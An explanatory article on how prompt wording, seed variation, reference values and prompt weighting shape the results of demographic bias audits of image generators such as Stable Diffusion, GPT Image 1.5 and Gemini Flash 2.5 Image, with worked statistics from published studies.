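# Prompt wording and prompt diversity in bias audits of image generators

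## What a bias audit measures and where the prompt comes in

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Midjourney and the openly downloadable Stable Diffusion models are well-known examples. Prompts usually omit details that a picture has to show. Someone who types "a photo of a doctor" has not specified a gender, age or skin colour, but the doctor in the picture will appear to have all three. A bias audit collects many such pictures and counts who appears in them. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, surveyed the work on gender and found across many studies that generators tend to show men more often than women when the prompt names a profession.

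### From prompt and seed to picture

Most of these systems use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture is left. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe three parts that current generators share. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A larger network, steered by those numbers, removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation. A decoder then expands the picture. Skew can enter at any of the three. If the encoder gives "doctor" numbers close to those for "man", the later stages start from a skewed description, and the denoising network often exaggerates whatever majority its training pictures contained.

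An image generator takes two inputs, the prompt and the starting noise, and a number called the seed fixes that noise. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a widely available software library for diffusion models, explains that the software uses a different seed each time unless the user sets one, so repeated requests give different pictures. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture within a small tolerance. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) notes that the seed also controls any noise the sampler adds during generation.

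The same prompt can produce a different person when the seed, which sets the starting noise, changes. *Debias Anything* (2026) shows six pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from different seeds for the prompt "A face of a doctor", five of men and one of a woman. Six seeds for a firefighter gave six men. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of people from particular groups. They kept a neutral prompt and the generator fixed, and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the picture's score on a reward model, a program that rates image quality. With two of the reward models, a classifier labelled the person White in more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people.

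The gender of the person in a generated image seems to be determined within a short stretch of the denoising process. *Critical windows* (2024) took 200 Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits of a laboratory technician, added noise back for a varying number of steps out of 100, and let the model denoise them again. After 80 steps of added noise, over 80% of the new portraits still showed the original gender. After 84 steps, about half did, roughly what chance would give.

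### Group shares and reference values

In these audits, representational bias means that a generator's output tends to favour some demographic groups over others. To detect it, auditors use a neutral prompt, which describes a person without stating the attribute under audit. For example, "a photo of a nurse" is neutral for gender, but would stop being neutral if the auditor added "female" before "nurse". Most auditors write their neutral prompts from a prompt template, a sentence with a slot they can fill with many terms, such as "a photo of a [occupation]".

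Bias audits count generated figures by their appearance. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) points out that these figures have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so "perceived gender" means the gender that a viewer or classifier reads from the picture. The group share is the proportion of a prompt's images that receive a given label, such as "man".

To measure bias, auditors must compare a group's share of the generated images with a reference value. The difference between the two is the skew. Auditors have used three kinds of reference value: parity (50% for two genders), workforce or census statistics, and the make-up of the generator's training data. The choice can greatly change the skew. Smith and colleagues cite a result in which the prompt "engineer" gave about 10% women, while women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta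 and Brown, 2026) cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 16% for women among engineers. The 10% share is therefore about 40 points below parity, 15 below the training data and 6 below the workforce figure.

The choice of reference value can change which of two occupations looks more skewed. Gupta and Brown found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed men in 98% of pilot images and 45% of teacher images, which puts pilot images 48 percentage points from parity and teacher images 5. But women make up 9% of pilots and 74% of teachers in the US workforce, so when the workforce is the reference, pilot images are off by 7 points and teacher images by 19.

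### The steps of an audit

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), for example, audited three generators for race and skin tone in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*.

1. **Write the prompts.** For occupations the template was "A person who works as a [occupation]", with 50 occupations in the slot. Two more templates covered 50 places and 50 surnames. Every prompt ended with the same request for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait of exactly one person facing the camera, because such pictures are easier to classify.
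2. **Generate many images.** Each of the 150 prompts went to each generator 100 times, which makes 15,000 images per generator.
3. **Label them.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that accepts images as well as text, sorted each picture into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The team measured skin tone separately, from colour values.
4. **Compare.** The team set the resulting shares beside US census data for the same occupation, place or surname.

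The second step is needed because images vary with the seed. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults, reports that results from two single seeds correlated at only 0.62, while the mean of three seeds reached a reliability of 0.83, so one picture per prompt is weak evidence.

For the third step, some auditors pay human annotators and others run a face classifier. A common automated method uses CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in one numerical space. An image gets the label "woman" if it lies closer to "a photo of a woman" than to "a photo of a man". Auditors can also ask a model that answers questions about images what the person's gender is. Errors from any of these methods also affect the group share.

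### What a single prompt can estimate

Let p(s) be the probability that a prompt with the exact text s, run with a randomly drawn seed, yields an image of the given group. This probability is specific to one version of one generator at fixed settings. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, for instance, that demographic shares can shift with the guidance scale, a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the denoising.

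An auditor estimates p(s) by generating n images from s, counting the k images that show the group, and calculating k/n. The estimate varies from one batch of seeds to the next. This variation, called sampling noise, has a standard deviation of √(p(s)(1 − p(s))/n). The six doctors above give an estimate of 5/6, or 83% men, but a sample that small is compatible with any true value from about 36% to over 99%. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 images and about 1 point with 10,000.

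Generating more images from s therefore brings the estimate closer to p(s), but it does not help estimate p(s′), where s′ is another way of asking for the same picture. The two values may not be close. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney showed men in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role.

Using a template does not avoid this problem. Let t be the template and o the occupation in its slot. An audit of 146 occupations with one template estimates 146 values of p(t(o)), all with the same t. The auditor can compare nurses with pilots or average over all 146, and both results hold for that template. The statement "this generator shows 80% men for chief executives" is broader because it omits the wording. It is true only if the wording makes little difference, which a single-template audit cannot check.

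### How the early audits chose their wording

Three audits from 2022 and 2023 largely set the pattern for later ones. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with character descriptions and occupations. Luccioni and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on occupations, personality traits, everyday situations and the plain prompt "person". All three teams tried several wordings before settling on one.

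| Audit | Wording the team kept | Wordings it tried and dropped | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | "A photo of the face of [X]" | "a photo of [X]", the same phrase with "person" added at the end, and a version with "a person working as [X]" | Clearer, more visible faces |
| Luccioni and colleagues | "Photo portrait of a [X]" | "Photo of", "Photograph of", "Portrait of", "Close up of" | Most realistic results |
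| Naik and Nushi | "a portrait of a [X]" for DALL·E 2; "a photo of a [X]" for Stable Diffusion | "a picture of a [X]", "a [X]" | Best image quality on each model, including real and prominent faces |

A short neutral phrase seemed like a natural control. The reasoning was that if the prompt leaves gender out, any imbalance in the pictures must come from the generator and not from the user. Naik and Nushi wrote that default prompts let them study bias "without the interference of prompt crafting". A fixed template also resembles a controlled experiment, because only one word changes. Bianchi and colleagues argued that ordinary users could plausibly type simple everyday phrases. Whoever labels the images also needs to see a face, so Naik and Nushi had to leave out prompts such as "a garbage collector", which tended to produce pictures of rubbish containers.

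The audits found large gender disparities. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt and reported 100% women for housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants. Luccioni and colleagues generated 210 images per occupation with each system and ran a captioning program over them rather than assigning a gender to each figure. Among the captions for DALL·E 2 images that contained a gendered word, 20% mentioned a woman, while women make up 47% of workers in the official figures for the same occupations. Naik and Nushi had three annotators label 50 images per occupation and found that DALL·E 2 came within 5 percentage points of the US workforce share of women in only 8 of 43 occupations. A prompt prefix is unlikely to eliminate gaps this large.

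Still, all three teams chose their wording based on how the pictures looked. That is a sensible way to test whether an image can be labelled, but it doesn't show that the group share would be the same under another wording. Only Bianchi and colleagues addressed this, saying in an appendix that all their templates gave similar results, but they published no figures. Occupations already depicted as 100% women are also a poor test of wording, because a prompt that favoured women even more would not change the result.

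In Naik and Nushi's study, 70% of the DALL·E 2 images for "person" showed men, against 28% for Stable Diffusion. According to the paper, all queries included the prefixes. If so, one model received "a portrait of a person" and the other "a photo of a person", and the comparison mixes the effect of the generator with the effect of the wording.

### Common practice now

Templates became the norm. Of the 22 evaluation set-ups that Wu and colleagues tabulated in 2024, 15 took their prompts from templates alone; the rest used image captions, sentences from a language model, or a mixture. Recent audits are often larger without being more varied in wording. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) sent one set of simple prompts to 27 generators and analysed 51,300 faces. It studied attractiveness rather than group shares, but its design is typical.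 Giving every system the same prompts allows a cleaner comparison than using different prefixes, though the comparison holds only for those prompts. Mucher and colleagues likewise used 150 prompts, each on a different subject and in a single wording.

Smith and colleagues' survey of papers from 2022 to 2025 finds that auditors now use automated tools to label images at scale, then compare each group's share with parity or with workforce statistics. Few auditors justify their choice of benchmark, and fewer still say in advance how large a deviation they would accept. Smith and colleagues object that a claim of fairness without such a limit does not account for labeling errors or for variation across prompts and seeds. They would require a tolerance band and a stated uncertainty for any claim that a generator is fair, but would accept measurements without them in exploratory work.

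Some auditors have begun to vary the wording deliberately. Gupta and Brown used five templates for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a {occupation}" and "a person working as a {occupation}", with 20 images per template. This gives five estimates of p(s) for every occupation and model, but each has a margin of error of roughly 22 points when the share is near one half.

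## What happens when near-synonyms are swapped

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the neutral prompts "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone" on two commercial generators. For one of the generators, the choice of phrase determined whether most of the pictures showed men or women, a difference few users would expect from near-synonyms.

### Four phrases, 400 images each

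The generators were OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Balestri added the word "photorealistic" after each phrase to discourage drawings. Each model made 400 images per phrase, for a total of 3,200. Balestri changed no default setting except the image size, fixed no seeds and discarded no images. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, found a face in every picture and labelled each face as a man's or a woman's, with an estimated age and a racial category.

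The table gives the share of men. The counts follow from the published percentages and add up to the published totals.

| Phrase | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% (397 of 400) | 13.5% (54 of 400) |
| "a person" | 63.7% (255 of 400) | 1.0% (4 of 400) |
| "an individual" | 92.0% (368 of 400) | 10.2% (41 of 400) |
| "someone" | 27.5% (110 of 400) | 0.5% (2 of 400) |
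| All four together | 70.6% (1,130 of 1,600) | 6.3% (101 of 1,600) |

GPT Image 1.5's output went from almost all men to nearly three-quarters women when "a human being" in the prompt became "someone". With 400 images per phrase, the standard error of the share of women is at most 2.5 percentage points, and it is smaller for shares near 0% or 100%. The 72-point gap between the two phrases is more than 30 times the standard error of the difference. Even the closest pair, "a human being" and "an individual", differs by 7 points, about five times the standard error. A second batch of 400 images per phrase would almost certainly show the same pattern.

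The two models lean in opposite directions for three of the phrases, but both show mostly women for "someone", although Balestri writes that the opposite leanings hold across all the phrases. The overall figure of 70.6% men for GPT Image 1.5 also depends heavily on which phrases are included. It would be 85% without "someone" and 61% without "a human being".

The paper calls the effect of wording negligible for Gemini. That is fair as a claim about which gender forms the majority, because women make up at least 86% of the images under every phrase, but it is wrong about how often men appear. Men are 27 times as common under "a human being" (13.5%) as under "someone" (0.5%), and the 13-point gap is more than seven times the noise. An auditor checking whether men had become less rare in a new version could mistake a change of phrase for a change in the model.

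Although the two models have opposite majorities, both produce the most men for "a human being", followed by "an individual", "a person" and "someone". Gemini's figures are too close to separate the first two phrases from each other, or the last two, but the gap between the pairs is clear. On these four phrases, the size of the wording effect differs greatly between the models but its direction hardly differs, which only partly supports Balestri's conclusion that wording has no uniform influence across systems.

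### Race, age and skin tone

DeepFace classified 96.9% of the GPT images and 95.9% of the Gemini images as White. It found no Black or Asian faces among Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and 6 Asian faces among GPT's. Balestri reports that the pattern was stable across the phrases. Another bare request gave similar results. Harvard College describes a senior thesis in which a student asked Nano Banana and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-Image-1, to "render a realistic image of a human", and mostly got someone young and white. But shares this close to 100% are a poor test of whether wording matters, and the same problem affects the occupations that Bianchi and colleagues found to be all women.

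Age and skin tone had more room to change. Balestri corrected for the lighting using the brightest parts of the background, masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and then measured skin tone from the colours in the picture. The Monk scale in the table runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Phrase | Mean age, GPT | Mean age, Gemini | Mean Monk tone, GPT | Mean Monk tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
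| "a human being" | 33.7 | 24.1 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 31.2 | 28.1 | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 32.9 | 25.3 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 29.0 | 28.5 | 3.42 | 4.49 |

In GPT Image 1.5, the change in gender mix could explain the change in age. If men averaged about 34 years and women about 27 under every phrase, the gender mix alone would reproduce all four mean ages to within half a year. Gender alone cannot explain the change in Gemini, whose "someone" images are nearly all women and average 28.5 years. If the women under "a human being" had the same average age, the 13.5% who are men would need a negative average age to bring the overall mean down to 24.1. The phrase must therefore also have changed how old the women looked.

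Gemini's images show that two phrases can match on one attribute and differ on another. "A person" and "someone" gave 99.0% and 99.5% women, with mean ages less than half a year apart. But skin tone differed on the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). More than 70% of the "a person" images were type III or darker, against about 31% for "someone". An audit of gender and age alone would miss this difference. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or warm-toned make-up, which the colour measurement picks up along with the skin. Make-up and leftover lighting effects may therefore explain part of the difference, though not because one phrase produced more women, since the shares were nearly equal.

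### Five phrases across 3,217 scenarios

A much larger study found far less sensitivity to the same kind of swap. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,217 gender-neutral scenarios covering everyday activities, objects and settings. They worded each one with five different subjects: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". For a scenario about reading a book, for example, the prompts would describe a person reading a book, an individual reading a book, and so on.

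Five openly available models made 40 images for each version, so 200 per scenario and about 3.2 million in total before filtering. For the Stable Diffusion models, the team put "a high-quality picture of" in front of the prompt. On average, the choice of subject had only a slight effect on the gender of the people shown, and the effects roughly cancelled out, with "individual" shifting the images towards men and "person" towards women.

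A slight average lean can still be more than noise. With 40 images, the noise can reach 8 points in a single share and 11 points in the difference between two phrases. Averaged over 3,217 scenarios, the noise in that difference falls to about 0.2 points per model if filtering removes few images, so an average lean of one point would be well above it.

In Balestri's data, "individual" also drew more men than "a person" in both commercial models, by 28 points in GPT Image 1.5 and by 9 in Gemini. Both studies therefore found a shift toward men, but its size differed between them. How large a shift an auditor should expect depends on why the studies differ.

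### Why the effects differ in size

The choice of phrases is not the reason. Girrbach and colleagues tested three of the four, omitting only "a human being", which gave GPT Image 1.5 its most extreme result. Those three alone range from 27.5% to 92.0% men in that model, a spread of more than 64 points.

The rest of the prompt is a more likely explanation. Balestri's prompts contain almost nothing besides the phrase, so the phrase is the model's only cue to who should appear. A prompt that adds an activity or a job supplies a second and perhaps much stronger cue. If the model nearly always draws a mechanic as a man, calling the mechanic a person rather than an individual makes little difference.

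When a scenario already shows almost all men or almost no men, a swap can greatly change the odds (the number of men divided by the number of women) but barely change the percentage of men. In GPT Image 1.5, replacing "a person" with "an individual" changed the count from 255 men and 145 women to 368 men and 32 women, which multiplies the odds by about 6.5. If the swap had the same effect on the odds in every scenario, one with 50% men would rise to 87%, but one with 99% would rise only to 99.8%, and one with 1% only to 6%. Gemini seems to show this pattern even without an activity in the prompt. The same swap raised its number of men from 4 to 41, a modest change in percentage points but roughly an elevenfold change in the odds. Because the initial count was only four, the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to about 32, a range that includes GPT's 6.5.

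Some evidence suggests that naming a job can keep gender steady when the rest of the prompt changes. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested 92 jobs on four open models, first with no setting ("a photo of a nurse"), then with an activity and place that suited the job, and then with ones that did not. Nurses were women in 99% of images from every model, and the share moved by at most 5 points between the three conditions. Carpenters were men in 97% to 100% of images, and that share moved by at most 6.7 points. However, the researchers chose these two jobs to illustrate stable associations, and they varied the surroundings, not the word for the person. The examples show that changing the setting has little effect on gender for some jobs, but not how many jobs this applies to.

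The same paper has a more direct result on rewording, but the test behind it is weak. Kolli and colleagues report that 92.1% of the labels describing people, which include clothing and body type as well as gender, stayed the same across rewordings and changes of place and activity. "Stayed the same" means that a chi-squared test, a standard check for differences between counts, found no significant change. Each prompt had only 10 images per model. With two batches of ten, such a test would not detect a difference between 5 women and 9, so a shift of 40 percentage points could pass as no change. Most of the labels were also so rare that they would look stable under almost any wording. On average, a label describing people appeared in under 2% of the images made without a setting.

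Naming a job doesn't always keep the share of men constant either. Gupta and Brown saw open models shift with the wording even though every prompt named a job. The argument from odds works only for scenarios close to 0% or 100% men. In a balanced scenario, a sixfold change in the odds would be obvious. If the average effect is still small, either most of the scenarios were lopsided, the open models respond less to the phrase, or large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

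It is plausible that the models themselves differ, since the two studies have none in common. Balestri's two systems diverged widely on identical prompts, with a range of 72 points for one and 13 for the other. The five open models, by contrast, closely matched one another in which scenarios showed men and which showed women. A commercial service may also process prompts in ways that a downloaded model does not, such as using a language model to expand a short prompt before the image generator receives it. Balestri suggests that Gemini's tendency to show women may come from overcorrection of a male bias, and that GPT's tendency to show men may come from less curated training pictures. But the study treated both systems as black boxes, so it could not check either idea. Even if both are right, they explain only each model's general leaning, not why results for "someone" differ so much from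 those for "an individual".

The average effect over thousands of scenarios can be small even when the shifts in individual scenarios are large, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If "individual" raised the share of men by 30 points in half the scenarios and lowered it by 30 in the other half, the average effect would be zero, but an auditor using any one of those scenarios would still get a result that depended on the phrase. Forty images per version are too few to test for such shifts one scenario at a time, since the 95% margin on a difference between two phrases can reach 22 points. They are enough to test for them across the whole collection, because noise alone would scatter the 3,217 differences by a predictable amount, and any scatter beyond that would have to come from real shifts.

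Researchers could therefore use the images that Girrbach and colleagues have already made to answer two of the open questions, which the published averages leave unresolved. Comparing the scatter with the expected noise would show whether large shifts cancelled out. Sorting the scenarios by their overall share of men would show whether the phrase matters more in balanced scenarios than in lopsided ones, as the argument from odds implies.

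Existing images cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the bare phrase, because every commercial model in the comparison received bare phrases and every open model received scenarios. Separating them would require testing bare phrases on an open model and phrases with an activity on GPT Image 1.5. Testing the three phrases that both studies used, with and without one balanced activity, on one commercial model and one open model would take 4,800 images at 400 per combination, only 1.5 times as many as Balestri made. Several activities would be better, because a single activity might have its own quirks. If GPT Image 1.5 still swung from men to women when "an individual" and "someone" were both reading a book, the bare phrase could not be the whole explanation. If the swing disappeared there and a similar one appeared in the open model's images from bare phrases, the missing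 context would be the likely cause, and audits built on prompts like "a person" would need far more care over wording than audits built on activities.

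## Deciding which prompts the result should speak for

An audit with several prompts produces several group shares, and the auditor has to decide how much each one counts towards the headline figure. Let w(s) be the weight of prompt s, with all the weights adding up to 1. The headline figure is the weighted average

P = Σ w(s) p(s),

where p(s) is again the probability that prompt s yields an image of the group. The prompts and their weights together form the target prompt population, and the result describes that population only. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, use the same average for any object or attribute that a detector can find in a picture, and argue that the purpose of the audit should determine the choice of prompts.

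Many auditors choose weights without saying so. Making the same number of images from every prompt and pooling them weights each prompt equally. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* combines its 82.1% men for named occupations and 65.7% for described roles into 73.9%, because each wording supplied half of the 134 images. If users named the occupation nine times out of ten, an average weighted by usage would be 80.5%. The choice of subjects also affects the overall figure. Gupta and Brown found 76.4% men over 8,000 images, using ten historically male-dominated occupations and ten historically female-dominated ones. The female-dominated ten gave 57.6% men, so the other ten must have given about 95%.

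### How weights can flip a majority

Across the four neutral phrases that Balestri tested on GPT Image 1.5, the share of men ran from 27.5% for "someone" to 99.2% for "a human being". With equal weights, the average is 70.6% men. Now suppose that 70% of the requests say "someone" and the other three phrases account for 10% each:

0.7 × 27.5 + 0.1 × (99.2 + 63.7 + 92.0) = 44.7

Women are now the majority, although the model and the images are the same. If the other three phrases share the remaining weight equally, women become the majority once "someone" has more than about 61% of the total. Other weights could produce any figure from 27.5% to 99.2%. Nobody has published how often people use each phrase, so there is no basis for treating either 70.6% or 44.7% as what users typically get.

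Some conclusions hold whatever weights the auditor chooses. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image gave between 0.5% and 13.5% men for the same phrases, so any weighted average must also lie in that range. The auditor can therefore say that the model shows mostly women for these phrases.

A weighted average of shares can also hide skew, because prompts that favour men cancel prompts that favour women. If "someone" had 61% of the weight, GPT Image 1.5 would average almost 50% men, though none of the four phrases is within 13 points of parity. An auditor who wants to know how skewed the images from a typical request are should instead average each prompt's distance from the reference value r, Σ w(s) |p(s) − r|. With equal weights and parity as the reference, that distance is about 32 points, while the 70.6% average is 20.6 points from parity.

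The two calculations can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has improved. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men fell from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but the average distance from parity barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points. The newer model showed mostly women in seven of the ten female-dominated occupations, compared with two to four in the earlier models. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore probably new skew toward women.

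### Four questions, four sets of prompts

Auditors usually want to answer one of four questions, and each calls for a different target:

- **What is the default?** The target is a set of interchangeable neutral phrases, such as "a person" and "someone".
- **What do people see?** The target is the requests that users really make, with weights that match how often they make them.
- **Where does skew lie?** The target is a wide range of topics, and the auditor reports each topic separately.
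- **How bad can it get?** The target is whichever natural wording gives the most skew, so that one prompt has all the weight.

Abdel Magid and colleagues' guide matches an auditor's goal to a source of prompts. The last column below adds the closest of the four questions.

| Auditor's goal | Prompts they recommend | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Test specific concepts in a controlled way | A small set designed by hand | What is the default? |
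| Check and extend biases that earlier work reported | Prompts from earlier audits, such as about 300 US professions | Where does skew lie? |
| Add numbers to a qualitative study | More prompts based on that study's findings | Where does skew lie? |
| Audit a large dataset of human preferences | The users' prompts and the images they preferred | What do people see? |
| Audit a large synthetic dataset | The class labels that served as prompts | None; the dataset fixes the prompts |

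The guide is a useful start, but it has no row for the worst wording or for everyday requests to a particular service. It also leaves the auditor to choose the weights. In one controlled test, the team gave equal weight to nine prompts that combined three ages with "jogging", "sprinting" and "running". Stable Diffusion 2.1 included a woman in roughly 60% of the jogging images and a man in about 80% of the running images. An average over all nine prompts would have hidden that difference.

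### Neutral phrases and the case for a single prompt

The result for a bare phrase such as "a person" mostly reflects the system's own default. Balestri calls such prompts "diagnostic probes" rather than neutral instructions. They are useful for comparing systems and don't require workforce statistics. But few users are likely to ask for only "an individual", and there is no complete list of neutral phrases and no obvious way to weight them. Reporting the results for each phrase separately avoids the need for weights. Balestri concludes that audits should treat prompt diversity as "a first-class variable" instead of relying on one neutral prompt.

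A single prompt still has advantages. It needs only 400 images to estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points, avoids having to weight different prompts, and allows comparisons over time. Gupta and Brown ran the same five templates and 20 seeds through four Stable Diffusion releases, so a change of wording cannot explain why the share of men rose from 77.3% in version 2.1 to 81.0% in SDXL. A fixed set of prompts allows the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applied one evaluation to 103 models and found marginal improvement from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 3.5, but more bias in models specialised for art and animation.

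Some audits need only one prompt wording. If a slide-making program always sends "a photo of a [occupation]" to the generator, adding other wordings would make an audit of that program less accurate. A developer checking whether an update changed the result for one known prompt also needs only that prompt.

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion by treating the trend for one prompt as the trend for the whole model. Teachers were men in 76% to 83% of images from the three older Stable Diffusion models and in 45% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Over the same releases, the share of pilots shown as men rose from 80–88% to 98%. An auditor would have reported less male skew from the teacher prompt alone and more from the pilot prompt alone.

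### What users really ask for

When an audit makes a claim about what people see, it is natural to weight each prompt by how often users send it. Companies that run image generators have this information, but outside auditors mostly rely on public logs, which are old and come from unusual groups of users.

*DiffusionDB* (2022) collected 14 million images and their prompts from the Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform. The dataset's creators suspect that the server's users were AI art enthusiasts, because they had started using the model before it was public. They also warn that findings may not carry over to other generators. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) used all 1.8 million unique prompts in that dataset to study how users describe gender. Another dataset, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), comes from Midjourney's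 Discord channels. The prompt in its sample record, from February 2023, is "painted rose petals", which an audit of how people are depicted could not use.

A later log, Civiverse, covers October 2023 to April 2024 and 52,905 contributors to CivitAI, a site for sharing customised versions of Stable Diffusion and the pictures people make with them. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed its prompts. Their counts show that even a complete log does not settle the weights:

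- **By submission:** every request counts, including repeats. Repeats made up between 40% and 57% of each month's submissions.
- **By unique prompt:** each text counts once. The 47% of users who resubmitted prompts in every month they were active then account for 72% of the weight, while the 39% who never repeated one account for only 3%.
- **By user:** each person counts equally, so heavy users no longer dominate.

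Counting submissions suits an audit of the pictures a service produces, while counting users suits an audit of what a typical user gets. An auditor should also work from the original text of the prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic removed common words and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms before comparing prompts. That suits their study of repetition, but it could erase the small differences in wording that an auditor is trying to measure.

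Many real requests also state the attribute under audit. For example, a common pattern in Civiverse begins "1 girl, 30 years, looking at viewer". Such prompts affect what people see, but the user has chosen the gender. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) studied images that users shared on CivitAI in 2023 and 2024. In a sample of 40,636, a classifier found 6.24 women for every man, or about 86% women. Gupta and Brown's neutral occupation prompts produced 76% men on standard Stable Diffusion models. The CivitAI figure combines the effects of users' requests, customised models and users' choices about what to post, so the two results are compatible. CivitAI's subject matter is also unusual. The share of images it rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

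To isolate the generator's contribution, an auditor would keep only requests that ask for a person without stating gender, run them on the current system, and weight the resulting gender shares by how often each request is made. As of late 2026, no one seems to have done such an audit on a recent log. Researchers who use real prompts may use very few. *LightFair* (2025) tested its bias-reduction method on 16 random prompts from DiffusionDB.

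Audits of prompt datasets avoid the argument over how to weight prompts, because they examine the dataset itself. Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten samples of 1,000 entries from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' prompts and preferred images that developers use to train and evaluate generators. They found child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised pictures of women and girls. Some of the sexual images came from prompts that had not asked for nudity; "Japanese redhead woman", for instance, had produced a naked figure. The dataset's creators took it offline after the team reported the findings.

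The same team also checked a synthetic copy of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copy's maker had generated its images by putting each ImageNet label into a prompt template. "Redbone", a breed of dog, had produced images of people, and "ski mask" had produced people with particular skin tones and hairstyles instead of ski masks. An audit that used only occupation prompts would not have found either problem.

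### Covering many topics

Broad coverage helps an auditor find skew that a list of jobs would miss. Occupations are popular partly because auditors can compare the results with official figures. Smith and colleagues note that manual audits often cover occupation and education and use workforce or enrolment statistics as the reference. But results for occupations can be a poor guide to results for other prompts. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) reports a bias score for SDXL of 0.752 over 100 prompts of several kinds, but 0.907 on the profession prompts among them.

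Across the 3,217 scenarios of Girrbach and colleagues, most occupations produced images of only men, whereas the share of women for objects formed a rough bell curve around 40%. Activities ranged from about 88% women for baby care to 3% for mowing. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) covered 160 topics, including character traits and life events. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed men in 90% of images for negative traits such as "ignorant" and in 37% for positive ones such as "smart". For retirement, it showed only men.

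An overall average of such a collection means little, because the weights depend on how the researchers assembled it rather than on what people request. Activities make up 44% of Girrbach and colleagues' scenarios because the list they came from had 1,405 entries. Discarding unusable images changes the weights again. Occupations were 18% of the scenarios but 24% of the usable images from Flux, one of the five models, because many pictures for the other topics had no identifiable person or showed both men and women. Reporting each topic separately avoids this problem, although topics other than occupations often have no official figure to compare the results with.

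### The worst natural wording

A company that wants to promise that no ordinary request will produce an extreme result needs to know the largest value of |p(s) − r| over all the wordings a user might plausibly type. This measure requires no usage data, and thousands of milder results cannot mask a rare but severe failure, as they can in an average.

The auditor has to decide in advance which prompts count as "natural". For example, "a person with a full beard" does not state a gender, but a result of 100% men would not be surprising. The result also depends on how hard the auditor searches for bad cases, and it does not show how many users would encounter them.

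The worst case can also be nearly the same for systems that differ greatly on average. Across Balestri's four phrases, the largest distance from parity is 49.2 points for GPT Image 1.5 and 49.5 for Gemini, both close to the maximum of 50. When the phrases are weighted equally, the average distance is about 32 points for GPT Image 1.5 and 44 for Gemini.

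## Writing the variants and checking that they are comparable

Once an auditor has decided which requests the result should describe, each request needs several wordings. A prompt such as "a headshot of a friendly nurse at work" has five features that can change separately: the noun for the person, the type of image, the adjective, the setting or action, and the language. Changing them one at a time shows which ones affect the group share.

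### The person and the type of image

The word used for the person can have a very large effect when the prompt contains little else. In Balestri's test, replacing "a human being" with "someone" shifted GPT Image 1.5's results by 72 points. Girrbach and colleagues compared five subject phrases in prompts that also described a scenario, and the choice of phrase made little difference on average.

There is much less evidence on words that specify the type of image, such as "portrait" and "headshot". In quick tests reported in *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, while "a portrait of a surgeon" reliably produced one person. But there seems to be no published test of whether such words also change who appears.

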